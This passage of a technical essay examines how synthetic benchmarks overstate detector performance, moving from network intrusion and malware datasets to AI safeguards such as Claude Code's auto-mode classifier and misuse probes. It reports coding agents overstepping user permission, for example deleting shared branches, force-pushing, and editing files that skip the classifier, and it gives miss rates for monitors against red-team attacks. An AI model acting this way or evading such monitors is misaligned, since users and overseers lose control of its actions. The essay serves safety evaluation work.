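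### Adding real traffic

Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulation with an equal number of hours of real traffic from their server, adjusting the timestamps so that the two appeared to occur at the same time. The version of their detector that had caught 79 attacks now caught none and raised no false alarms, because every value of the byte it checked had already appeared in the real traffic. Other versions raised many false alarms. One that read part of the destination port raised 1,664 and caught 4 attacks.

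They also tested more serious anomaly detectors, including four of their own, at a threshold that allowed 100 false alarms. For each detection, they judged whether the nature of the attack could explain it. For example, an unfamiliar address is a legitimate sign of a flood with forged source addresses, but not of an attack on a public web server.

| Detector | Caught, simulated traffic | Caught, mixed traffic | Legitimate, simulated | Legitimate, mixed |
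|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 | 41 | 61 | 27 |
| LERAD | 87 | 30 | 49 | 25 |
| PHAD | 51 | 23 | 31 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 12 | 16 | 10 |

Detectors caught 55% to 74% fewer attacks when real traffic was mixed into the simulated traffic. Removing artifacts explains only part of this drop, because legitimate detections also fell, by 38% to 56%. Real traffic is more varied, so a detector reaches its limit of 100 false alarms at a stricter threshold and misses attacks it could otherwise have recognised. LERAD learns its own rules and discards any that raise false alarms in a final check. It discarded 10% to 20% of its rules on simulated traffic and about half on mixed traffic.

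The four detectors ranked in the same order, so someone using the simulated data only to choose between them would have made the same choice. This is limited evidence that rankings carry over, because the four have related designs and come from the same laboratory.

The size of the fall is also specific to one server. Mahoney and Chan recorded their traffic about three years after the simulation, and some of its variety came from newer software. The traffic also contained real attacks, including 33 suspicious web requests, which may have taught the detectors to accept similar ones. The test attacks were still staged, so the experiment measured the effect of a more realistic background, not how well the detectors caught real intrusions. But Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues found similar faults in the data with a different tool. In *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation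 Data with NetADHICT* (2009), they report that it easily revealed the lack of damaged packets, along with extreme variation over time.

### Why few anomaly detectors reached operators

By 2010 researchers had published a great many papers on learned anomaly detectors for networks, but few such systems were in operational use. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) tried to explain why. It argued that machine learning works best when it has examples of every class and has to decide which one a new item resembles. Anomaly detection instead involves recognising things unlike any in the training data, which only works if that data covers nearly all normal behaviour. Network traffic is so varied that this is hard to achieve even on one network.

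Mistakes also do more harm in attack detection than in product recommendation, because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm. Axelsson had already shown how easily false alarms outnumber real ones. An alarm may also indicate only that some traffic is unusual, leaving the analyst to work out whether the cause is an attack, a new program or a misconfigured printer. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap.

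They wanted researchers to explain why a detector catches some attacks and misses others, as well as report its score. Such an explanation would have quickly exposed the problem with the DARPA data, because the third byte of an address is not a plausible sign of a break-in. Stanford lecture slides that draw on their paper also recommend narrowing a detector's scope, classifying known kinds of activity rather than looking for outliers, and giving analysts information that speeds up inspection.

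Sommer and Paxson argued from experience and did not measure how much each problem contributed. But their explanation also covers failures that artifacts alone do not explain. Even a detector whose 90% score was not inflated by artifacts could be useless to an operator if each alarm took an hour to interpret.

### CICIDS2017

Newer datasets replaced the old attacks and protocols but introduced new errors. CICIDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, contains five days of staged traffic and became one of the standard benchmarks. A program groups the packets into "flows", each meant to represent one exchange between two machines, and calculates about 80 features for each flow.

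*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) traced faults through the whole process. The program ended a flow at the first packet signalling that the connection should close, so the remaining closing packets became a separate flow with almost no content. If the connection was part of an attack, this fragment was also labelled an attack, although it looked the same as the end of any harmless connection. Some other "attack" flows carried no malicious content because the attempt had failed. Engelen and colleagues had to rebuild or relabel more than 20% of the traffic.

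Classifiers did better on the corrected data, so errors in a benchmark can make detectors look worse than they are. Suppose 250 of 1,000 flows labelled as attacks are harmless fragments. A detector that catches 95% of the 750 real attacks and ignores the fragments will appear to catch only 71% of attacks. One that also flags the fragments will appear to catch 96%, but it will flag similar fragments at the end of harmless connections too.

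*Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances It Makes* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) reports further faults, including duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and an unlabelled attack.

Correct labels still don't make results transferable. In *Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, much as Fomin later did by leaving out whole datasets of prompts. The classifiers were nearly perfect within a dataset but close to chance across datasets, apart from a few combinations. The study used CICIDS2017, a 2018 dataset and corrected versions of both, so it covers only two underlying collections of traffic. Because the same institute produced both using the same general method, one might expect transfer between them to be easier than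 transfer to an unrelated network.

More recently, researchers have tried to update detectors as traffic changes. Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, built a detector that compares recent traffic with older traffic, labels the new examples itself and retrains on a selection of them. Its F1 score was up to 11.72% higher than one competing method's and up to 7.42% higher than another's.

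These gains come from three public datasets. Mousavipour and colleagues describe one of them, CICIDS2017, as long-term, but it covers only five days, too few to show how a detector's performance changes over months of software updates. The detector also relies on harmless traffic being more consistent than attacks, which was far truer of Lincoln Laboratory's simulation than of Mahoney and Chan's server. A system that labels its own training data can also train on its own labeling errors, so the validity of the results depends on test labels that are correct and independent of the system.

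### Malware in the order it appeared

Malware researchers have millions of real samples, but their tests have also overstated performance. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) examined Android malware detectors, for which earlier studies had reported F1 scores as high as 0.99. Many studies had split their apps at random into training and test sets. A detector could therefore train on an app released in 2016 and be tested on a related app from 2014, whereas a detector in real use cannot learn from apps that have not been released yet.

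Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test of a malware detector. All training apps must be older than all test apps. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period must come from the same dates, since otherwise a detector can separate them by signs of age, such as calls to functions that only newer versions of Android offer. The test must contain a realistic share of malware. They applied these conditions to three published detectors, using about 129,000 apps from three years, and found that their earlier scores had been too high. Performance also tended to decline as the test apps got newer.

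The rule about the share of malware matters because F1 changes with that share even if a detector's error rates stay the same. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, F1 is 0.92 when half of the apps are malicious and 0.77 when a tenth are. Researchers therefore can't attribute the whole fall in F1 to ageing if they change both the dates and the share of malware.

The apps in these studies were real, but the test results were misleading because of how researchers selected and split the apps. A collection of real jailbreaks from company logs could mislead in the same way.

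### In defence of the simulations

The DARPA data gave most researchers a common test they would otherwise have lacked. Before 1998 they mainly used a handful of attacks or private traffic, so nobody else could repeat their results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Intrusion Detection Data Sets* describes the collections as the first standard data for evaluating network intrusion detectors. More than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data by the time the 1999 results appeared. McHugh called the evaluation flawed in many respects but knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison. Mahoney and Chan were able to find the data's faults because it was public, and they kept its attacks in their own mixed dataset because they thought most were accurate.

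The designers, Lippmann and colleagues, also warned that the low false alarm rates in the 1999 round, which proved to be the least reliable result, "should not be misinterpreted". They suggested that light, steady traffic and three weeks of tuning had kept the rates down, and planned to check them on live networks. Three members of the team later reviewed such tests with the US standards institute NIST. In *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, Mell, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous method existed for testing these systems.

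This defence is strongest for comparisons and for finding weaknesses, such as the failure to detect new attacks. It is weaker for absolute rates, because the stated goals of the 1998 evaluation also included "unbiased measurement of current performance levels". Later users of KDD Cup 99 received a table of records and had little reason to look up the warnings about the traffic it was derived from.

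### From packets to prompts

Before trusting a test of AI safeguards, its builders can try an equivalent of Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector on it, such as a detector that uses only the prompt's length or a single formatting mark. If this trivial detector scores close to the real ones, the test can't show that the real ones have learned anything about attacks. The word-counting classifier, for example, did very well on lists of harmful requests.

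Their repair is harder to copy for free text. They could count, field by field, how many values each packet field took in real and simulated traffic. Free text has no such fields, and signs of its origin are spread across vocabulary, tone, length and subject. Fomin deleted the most suspicious features from his probe and found that others carried the same information.

Mixing in real traffic could even make AI safeguards worse. Anomaly detectors learn only from normal traffic, so real traffic makes more values familiar and removes false clues, but most AI safeguards also learn from labelled attacks. If all the harmless examples come from users and a language model wrote all the attacks, a classifier can learn to tell people's writing from a model's. Mahoney and Chan had a smaller version of this problem because all their real traffic went to a single server. They had to alter some of the detectors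 or the data so that the destination address would not reveal which traffic was real. For prompts, it is safer to add real harmless traffic to the test, where it gives a better estimate of false alarms, and to train on attacks and harmless examples from the same mixture of sources.

Splitting data by time carries over well to red-team prompts if somebody has recorded when each attack first appeared. The date on which a model generated a prompt can't replace that record, because the prompt may use a technique that is years old. If a detector is built on a language model, the dates covered by that model's training data also need checking. Even if developers train the detector only on attacks from before 2025, the underlying model's training data may include web pages about later jailbreaks, which would make a test on those jailbreaks too easy.

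The logs of AI agents probably contain errors similar to the flow errors in CICIDS2017. Testers have to cut long sessions into pieces and label each piece, and a session that contains an attack also contains many harmless actions. If testers label every piece of such a session as an attack, a detector that correctly ignores a routine file listing is scored as having missed an attack.

Sommer and Paxson's semantic gap is probably narrower for short prompts, because a reviewer can usually read a flagged message and see what the user wanted. But labels for prompts can be less certain than labels for network attacks. Before recording an attack, Lincoln Laboratory could check whether the exploit gave the attacker control of the machine. There is often no similar check for a prompt, such as the question about SQL injection, which either an attacker or a student might ask.

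## AI safeguards measured on both synthetic and real data

Few developers of AI safeguards have published scores for the same detector on both synthetic and real cases. Two that have are Anthropic, for the classifier that approves its coding agent's actions, and Reflection AI, for its detector of hacking misuse. Each detector's miss rate on real cases was at least about three times its miss rate on synthetic ones. But the real and synthetic cases differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

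### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow these actions instead. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Its quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage would block an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.

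The classifier mainly guards against what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. In one incident, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server. Such cases involve no attacker, but the classifier still has to pick out a few dangerous actions among many harmless ones.

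Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from March 2026 on three datasets.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overeager actions missed (52 real) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the synthetic miss rate is about 4% to 7%. The 17% miss rate on the 52 real actions represents about nine misses, and its interval is about 9% to 30%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the real miss rate could be less than twice the synthetic rate or more than five times as high. The uncertainty is greater if several of the real actions came from the same session.

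The two sets also contain different behaviour. In the synthetic cases, the agent uploads sensitive data to an outside address, pushes code to an untrusted server or puts a password in a web address, often in disguised form. Anthropic found that when the classifier missed real actions, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. Users seldom say anything that could be mistaken for permission to send passwords to a stranger's server. Overeager actions would probably be harder to judge even if they were synthetic.

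Anthropic could separate the effect of realism from the effect of behaviour by also testing real data theft or synthetic overeager actions. The 52 real overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these actions and used them to decide what the classifier should read. It calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but the rate on new overeager actions could well be higher.

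The false positive rate is much more precise. It represents about 40 blocked actions, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. However, all of the actions came from Anthropic employees' sessions, and the classifier may respond differently to other companies' harmless work.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on something close to synthetic overeager behaviour. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete code branches. Many requests are vague about which items the user means, and each test environment contains forbidden items that closely resemble the permitted ones. Another Claude model labelled the agent's actions using a reference list of the permitted items for each request, and a human reviewer agreed with 44 of 50 sampled labels.

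Auto mode allowed 81% of the unsafe actions, nearly five times its miss rate on the real overeager actions. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because they designed their benchmark as a stress test. Part of the 81% also comes from actions that the classifier never evaluated.

| Type of action | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
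| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

Auto mode doesn't check edits to files inside the project folder, because users can normally review and reverse them. But in the benchmark, files in this folder represented the job queue and the cloud storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it edited the file that listed the objects. Deleting an object from a real cloud service normally takes a command or a network request, which the classifier would check. The 81% figure is therefore partly a result of how the benchmark was built, although some real projects keep files that control live systems.

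Among the actions it checked, the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones, so its decisions on this benchmark were almost unrelated to the labels. Either it applied the rules poorly or it lacked information about what they were.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that missing rules explained most of the errors. On AmPermBench, the permission checker in a newer version of Claude Code missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, compared with 93% for OpenAI's Codex and 80% for Alibaba's Qwen Code. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. For instance, some requests refer to "the stale jobs" instead of "my stale jobs", but the reference answer still permits only the user's own jobs.

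The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate for the original requests is 67% here and 54% in the first run because its checker's decisions can vary between runs. In three runs on the same 24 actions, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16. A single run of a small test can therefore be misleading even if the test cases are realistic.

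Using a stronger model as the checker did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses seemed to fall from 10 to 1, but the stronger model had refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

The high miss rates on AmPermBench therefore mostly concern actions that a user would object to but had not ruled out. Anthropic's incidents show that such cases occur in practice, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a related benchmark based partly on documented incidents, also uses vague instructions. It reports that agents crossed at least one boundary in 56% to 68% of runs, but this measures the agents' behaviour, not a safeguard's. When Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with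 the rules stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Vague requests thus made dangerous actions both more common and harder to detect.

### Paid testers and flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic published more evidence about auto mode when announcing that it would become the default for many subscribers. In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks while Claude Code asked them to approve its actions. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

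Auto mode's miss rate of 11% in this test falls between its miss rates on synthetic data theft and real overeager actions. The testers were real people, but the dangerous commands were staged. Misunderstandings about consent caused most of the real misses, and they are less likely when a command is clearly dangerous. The 11% is therefore not a good estimate of the share of real overeager actions that auto mode would miss.

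The testers may also have caught fewer dangerous commands than they would in ordinary work, because they used an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to protect. But inattention is a problem outside the study too, since users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving requests out of habit, but weaker evidence about how it compares with careful review.

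Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages exclude harm in unflagged sessions and depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. For example, if each mode had 63 harmful flagged sessions, the shares would be 6.3% for manual mode with 1,000 flagged sessions in total and 2.4% for auto mode with 2,625. Users also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

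For a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started with a 12% miss rate on these attacks, the new rate would be

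$$0.5 \times 12\% + 0.02 \times 88\% \approx 8\%.$$

The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks used to produce it. Anthropic says the 7% should not be taken as a miss rate on real traffic.

Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, and the only one measured on real dangerous actions is 17%. The classifier changed versions between tests, but the kind of action clearly affects the miss rate a great deal. The synthetic cases in Anthropic's first evaluation were easier to catch than the real ones, while those in AmPermBench were much harder.

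### Reflection AI's probe

Reflection AI's results allow a closer comparison because the company used the same detector, thresholds, misuse policy and labelling procedure for every source. The detector is a probe that reads the activations of the company's Beam model and scores each token for signs of hacking misuse. Alfano and colleagues set one threshold to flag at most 1% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, and another to flag at most 5%. They then tested the probe on conversations from their automated red-teaming, two outside suppliers and a source they call "deployment data".

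| Source | Harmful detected, 1% threshold | Harmful detected, 5% threshold | Harmless flagged, 1% threshold | Harmless flagged, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated red-teaming | 92.1% | 97.8% | 0.21% | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 72.7% | 92.5% | 1.32% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 89.8% | 1.75% | 19.30% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 98.1% | 3.61% | 9.64% |

At both thresholds, the probe caught a smaller share of harmful conversations in the deployment data than in the red-teaming data and flagged a larger share of harmless ones. A different threshold might improve one of these rates, but only by making the other worse.

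At both thresholds, the probe's miss rate for harmful conversations was about three and a half times as high in deployment as in red-teaming. It missed 27.3% in deployment and 7.9% in red-teaming at the stricter threshold, compared with 7.5% and 2.2% at the looser one. The looser threshold narrowed the gap in detection from 19 percentage points to 5, but the ratio between the miss rates barely changed. The difference in false positives is less certain, because 0.21% of the harmless red-teaming conversations is only about three of them.

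More than half of the probe's training conversations came from deployment data, so a lack of such training can't easily explain the gap. The deployment attacks may have been harder to detect. Results for the two suppliers, Gray Swan and Handshake, suggest that difficulty matters at least as much as whether an attack is real. Gray Swan's conversations were also made for testing, but at the stricter threshold the probe caught about the same share of them as of the attacks in the deployment data. Its detection rate on Handshake's conversations was slightly higher than on Reflection AI's own synthetic ones.

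Alfano and colleagues do not define "deployment data". The term suggests conversations from a service in use, but it could cover many kinds of users and products. The full corpus includes conversations that other models generated, which the researchers ran through Beam to obtain activations. Their counts imply that 1,459 of the 3,277 deployment conversations in the test set (45%) were harmful. The share would be far lower in an ordinary service, so the conversations were probably selected for likely misuse. If an earlier detector helped select them, attacks that it missed may be absent from the test.

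A language model also supplied the labels. It left 80 of 16,989 requests in the deployment data unlabelled (0.47%), compared with 5 of 9,208 in the red-teaming data (0.05%), which suggests that real requests were harder to label. Labelling errors could account for some of the gap. If 15% of the deployment conversations labelled harmful were actually harmless, and the probe correctly left all of these unflagged, its detection rate on the harmful ones would be 72.7% / 0.85, or about 86%. That would remove roughly two thirds of the gap at the stricter threshold. People would have to check the labels on a random sample from each source to find out whether such errors occurred.

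On SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless sessions at the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations. The validation conversations used to set that threshold were deliberately challenging, whereas ordinary coding often has nothing to do with hacking. An operator whose users mostly write ordinary software might therefore expect a false-alarm rate closer to 0.56% than to the 6.93% on deployment data, though a security company might not.

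Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an automated agent from Gray Swan had made on Beam without the probe. Of 15,507 attempts, 1,282 had succeeded, and the probe flagged all but 87 of those by the end of the response. The 87 it missed covered 16 of the 88 harmful goals. Like any replay, this one didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe.

### What adding deployment data changed

Before using synthetic data to train a detector, developers can check whether training on it transfers to slightly different synthetic data. Alfano and colleagues did this by changing one feature of their red-teaming data at a time. In one comparison, they trained a probe on conversations where a language model invented the results of the agent's commands, then tested it on conversations where the commands actually ran. They also varied which model generated the conversations and whether the requests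 were direct or adversarial.

The measure was a partial AUC covering only false positive rates up to 10%, which can be converted into the average detection rate over that range. Training on invented command results lowered this average by only about two percentage points compared with training on real results. The largest drop, less than six points, occurred when a probe trained on conversations generated by a DeepSeek model classified conversations generated by Beam.

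Moving outside the red-teaming data had a much larger effect. The researchers trained three types of probe, first on red-teaming conversations alone and then on a mixture of red-teaming, deployment and supplier data with a similar number of labelled passages. The results below are converted in the same way.

| Probe | Red-teaming test, trained on red-teaming only | Red-teaming test, mixed training | Deployment and supplier test, trained on red-teaming only | Deployment and supplier test, mixed training |
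|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 88% | 87% | 43% | 69% |
| MLP probe | 82% | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| Attention probe | 72% | 65% | 29% | 45% |

For Reflection AI's probe, mixed training raised average detection on the other sources by 26 points and lowered it on red-teaming data by about one point. A developer who tested only on red-teaming data would have seen no reason to collect the extra data, because the probe trained without it scored slightly higher.

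The earlier transfer checks would not have revealed the problem either. They varied the commands, the models and the style of request, but every conversation came from the same pipeline. Success on these checks shows that the probe didn't depend heavily on the features that were varied. Features that the conversations shared, such as the choice of goals, could still have made the test easier.

Alfano and colleagues added the deployment and supplier data at the same time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Some of the gain may also come from learning the judge's mistakes, since the same judge labelled the training and test data.

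### Long and multi-turn inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified ways real inputs to Gemini differ from short test prompts, then built data with those features. Their harmless examples include real user traffic, but specialists or models wrote the attacks. The study can therefore show which changes cause a detector to fail, but not how many real attacks the detector would miss.

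The most serious failure involved input length. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on requests they had combined with large amounts of code.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
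| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The detectors' miss rates look fairly similar on short attacks, at 9% to 15%, but range from 0.4% to 99% on long attacks.

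The linear probe failed because it averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens, and each scores 10 points higher than the surrounding text. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the request raises the average score by 5 points. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it raises the average by less than 0.001. An attention probe gives more weight to the tokens that seem relevant, but enough slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

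The MultiMax probe avoids this by using the highest-scoring tokens and ignoring the rest. But a long harmless document has many chances to contain one misleading token. Another version that took maximum scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. The rolling-window probe is a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any run of ten neighbouring tokens, so a single odd token has less influence.

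Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues got similar results at lower cost by changing the probe's design. They could do this only because testing on long inputs had revealed the problem.

The probes were less successful with multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation begins innocently and becomes harmful over several messages. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these attacks, even though the training data included conversations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many, but it flagged 20% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the probe. Passing uncertain cases from a probe to a language model gave a lower overall error than either alone, at a small fraction of the cost of using the language model every time.

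Google has since used findings from this work to deploy misuse probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues do not report what share of real attacks the deployed probes detect, so the effect of the improvements on actual misuse remains unknown.

### A comparison across many detectors

These studies do not show whether the detector that does best on synthetic attacks will also do best in use. To find out, researchers would have to run many detectors on one set of synthetic attacks and one set of real attacks, rank them on each, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. No published study of AI safeguards appears to include this comparison.

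The three probes in Reflection AI's training experiment ranked in the same order on both test sets, whichever training data they used. This is mildly encouraging, but three detectors would rank in the same order one time in six by chance. The probes also use the same model's activations and were trained on the same data, so they are more alike than the products operators usually choose between.

A wider comparison by Alfano and colleagues gave a very different result. They tested the three probes and three language models on their main test set, about half of which is deployment data, and on requests from CyberSecEval, a constructed benchmark. The figures below are partial AUCs for false positive rates up to 10%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

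| Detector | Main test, whole conversations | CyberSecEval, single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI's probe | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| MLP probe | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| Attention probe | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.910 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.910 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.886 | 0.893 |

The detectors' order on CyberSecEval is almost the reverse of their order on the main test, with a rank correlation of about −0.9. All three probes beat all three language models on the main test and lost to them on CyberSecEval. The exact order on CyberSecEval is uncertain because the scores are close together. The probes also had an advantage on the main test because they were trained on conversations from the same sources, while the language models had only a written policy. The two tests also differ in length and subject matter, so the reversal can't be attributed to real data alone. Even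 so, a developer who had used only CyberSecEval, the constructed benchmark, would have had little reason to choose the detector that did best on the main test.

The attention probe resembles one that Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described in November 2026 and some of Google's probes. Alfano and colleagues trained their own version on Reflection AI's data, so its results don't measure how well either company's detectors work.

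A useful study would need many more detectors. If researchers tested ten and found a correlation of 0.7 between the synthetic and real scores, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.13 to 0.92. With thirty detectors, it would be roughly 0.45 to 0.85. Several versions of one probe would add less information than the same number of independently developed detectors.

Different detectors are also hard to test on the same cases. A probe trained on Beam's activations can't read another model's without retraining. Yang and colleagues ran each permission checker on its own agent's actions, so the checkers' miss rates differ partly because the agents attempted different actions. Detectors that read text are easier to compare, because an operator could run several in the background on the same traffic and publish their scores without the conversations. Reviewers would also have to audit a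 random sample of the conversations that no detector flagged.

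## Turning a test score into a deployment estimate

Until somebody runs such a comparison, most operators will have only a synthetic score and what they can learn about their own traffic. They need to allow for chance in the test, and then for differences between real attacks and the test attacks. They can replace some of their assumptions with measurements by checking detection in live use.

### Sampling error

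Kaur's results concern harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for missed attacks. If a detector misses a share $p$ of attacks, it will catch all $n$ independent test attacks with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is close to $3/n$. For 520 attacks, the size of AdvBench, it gives the 0.57% mentioned earlier.

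A perfect score on 520 attacks rules out high miss rates much better than low ones. A detector that misses 1% of attacks would catch all 520 only 0.5% of the time, but one that misses 0.1% would do so 59% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 attacks to reduce that 59% to 5%.

Comparing two detectors takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs nearly 3,700 attacks per detector for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate. With 520 attacks, the chance is 23%.

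### Repeated templates

These figures assume independent attacks, and prompts made from the same template are not independent. The usual correction is the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per template family and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry roughly as much information as 294 independent ones.

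Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks, and its misses within a family of prompts have a correlation of 0.1. Once one prompt in a family gets through, each of the others has a 14.5% chance of getting through, rather than 5%.

When families differ in size, $m$ should be the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of trials. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) has 141 trials in nine groups, but four of the groups contain 118 of them. The average group has 15.67 trials, while $m$ is 26.29. If outcomes within each group are perfectly correlated, the effective sample size is 5.36, which is smaller than the number of groups. The study couldn't estimate the correlation because every trial had the same outcome. A tester whose detector catches every attack has the same problem and has to assume a value for the correlation.

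Kaur warns against using the effective sample size in an exact confidence interval. Such intervals are defined for a whole number of independent trials, while the design effect is an approximation for variances. The difference can be large, for example when a detector catches all 1,000 attacks in 40 families of 25 and the assumed correlation within each family is 0.1.

| Method | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
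|---|---|
| Exact interval, 1,000 independent attacks | 0.30% |
| Exact interval, 294 attacks | 1.01% |
| Beta-binomial model of the 40 families | 0.61% |

The beta-binomial model gives each family its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Kaur recommends publishing the ordinary exact interval next to one from such a model. Here the shortcut is too pessimistic, but the model's result also depends on how well a beta distribution describes the families' miss rates.

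Testers can instead resample whole families and recalculate the score each time, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests defences against social engineering, does this 10,000 times with 20 families of scenarios. It warns that the resulting intervals describe variation among its constructed scenarios and are not guarantees about deployment. The method fails when every family has the same score, because every resample then gives that score and the interval has zero width.

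A tester also has to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. The score for a detector that screens outputs would be ambiguous in the same way if the tester counted an attack as caught whenever the detector flagged any of five responses.

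### Adaptive campaigns

An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial, because the prompts aren't independent and the later ones are usually better. A second trial starts over with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the first. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise counts an adaptive attack with several passes as one trial with a fixed budget.

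Few tests include enough campaigns to give a tight bound. If five independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate of such campaigns is 45%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 failures in a row.

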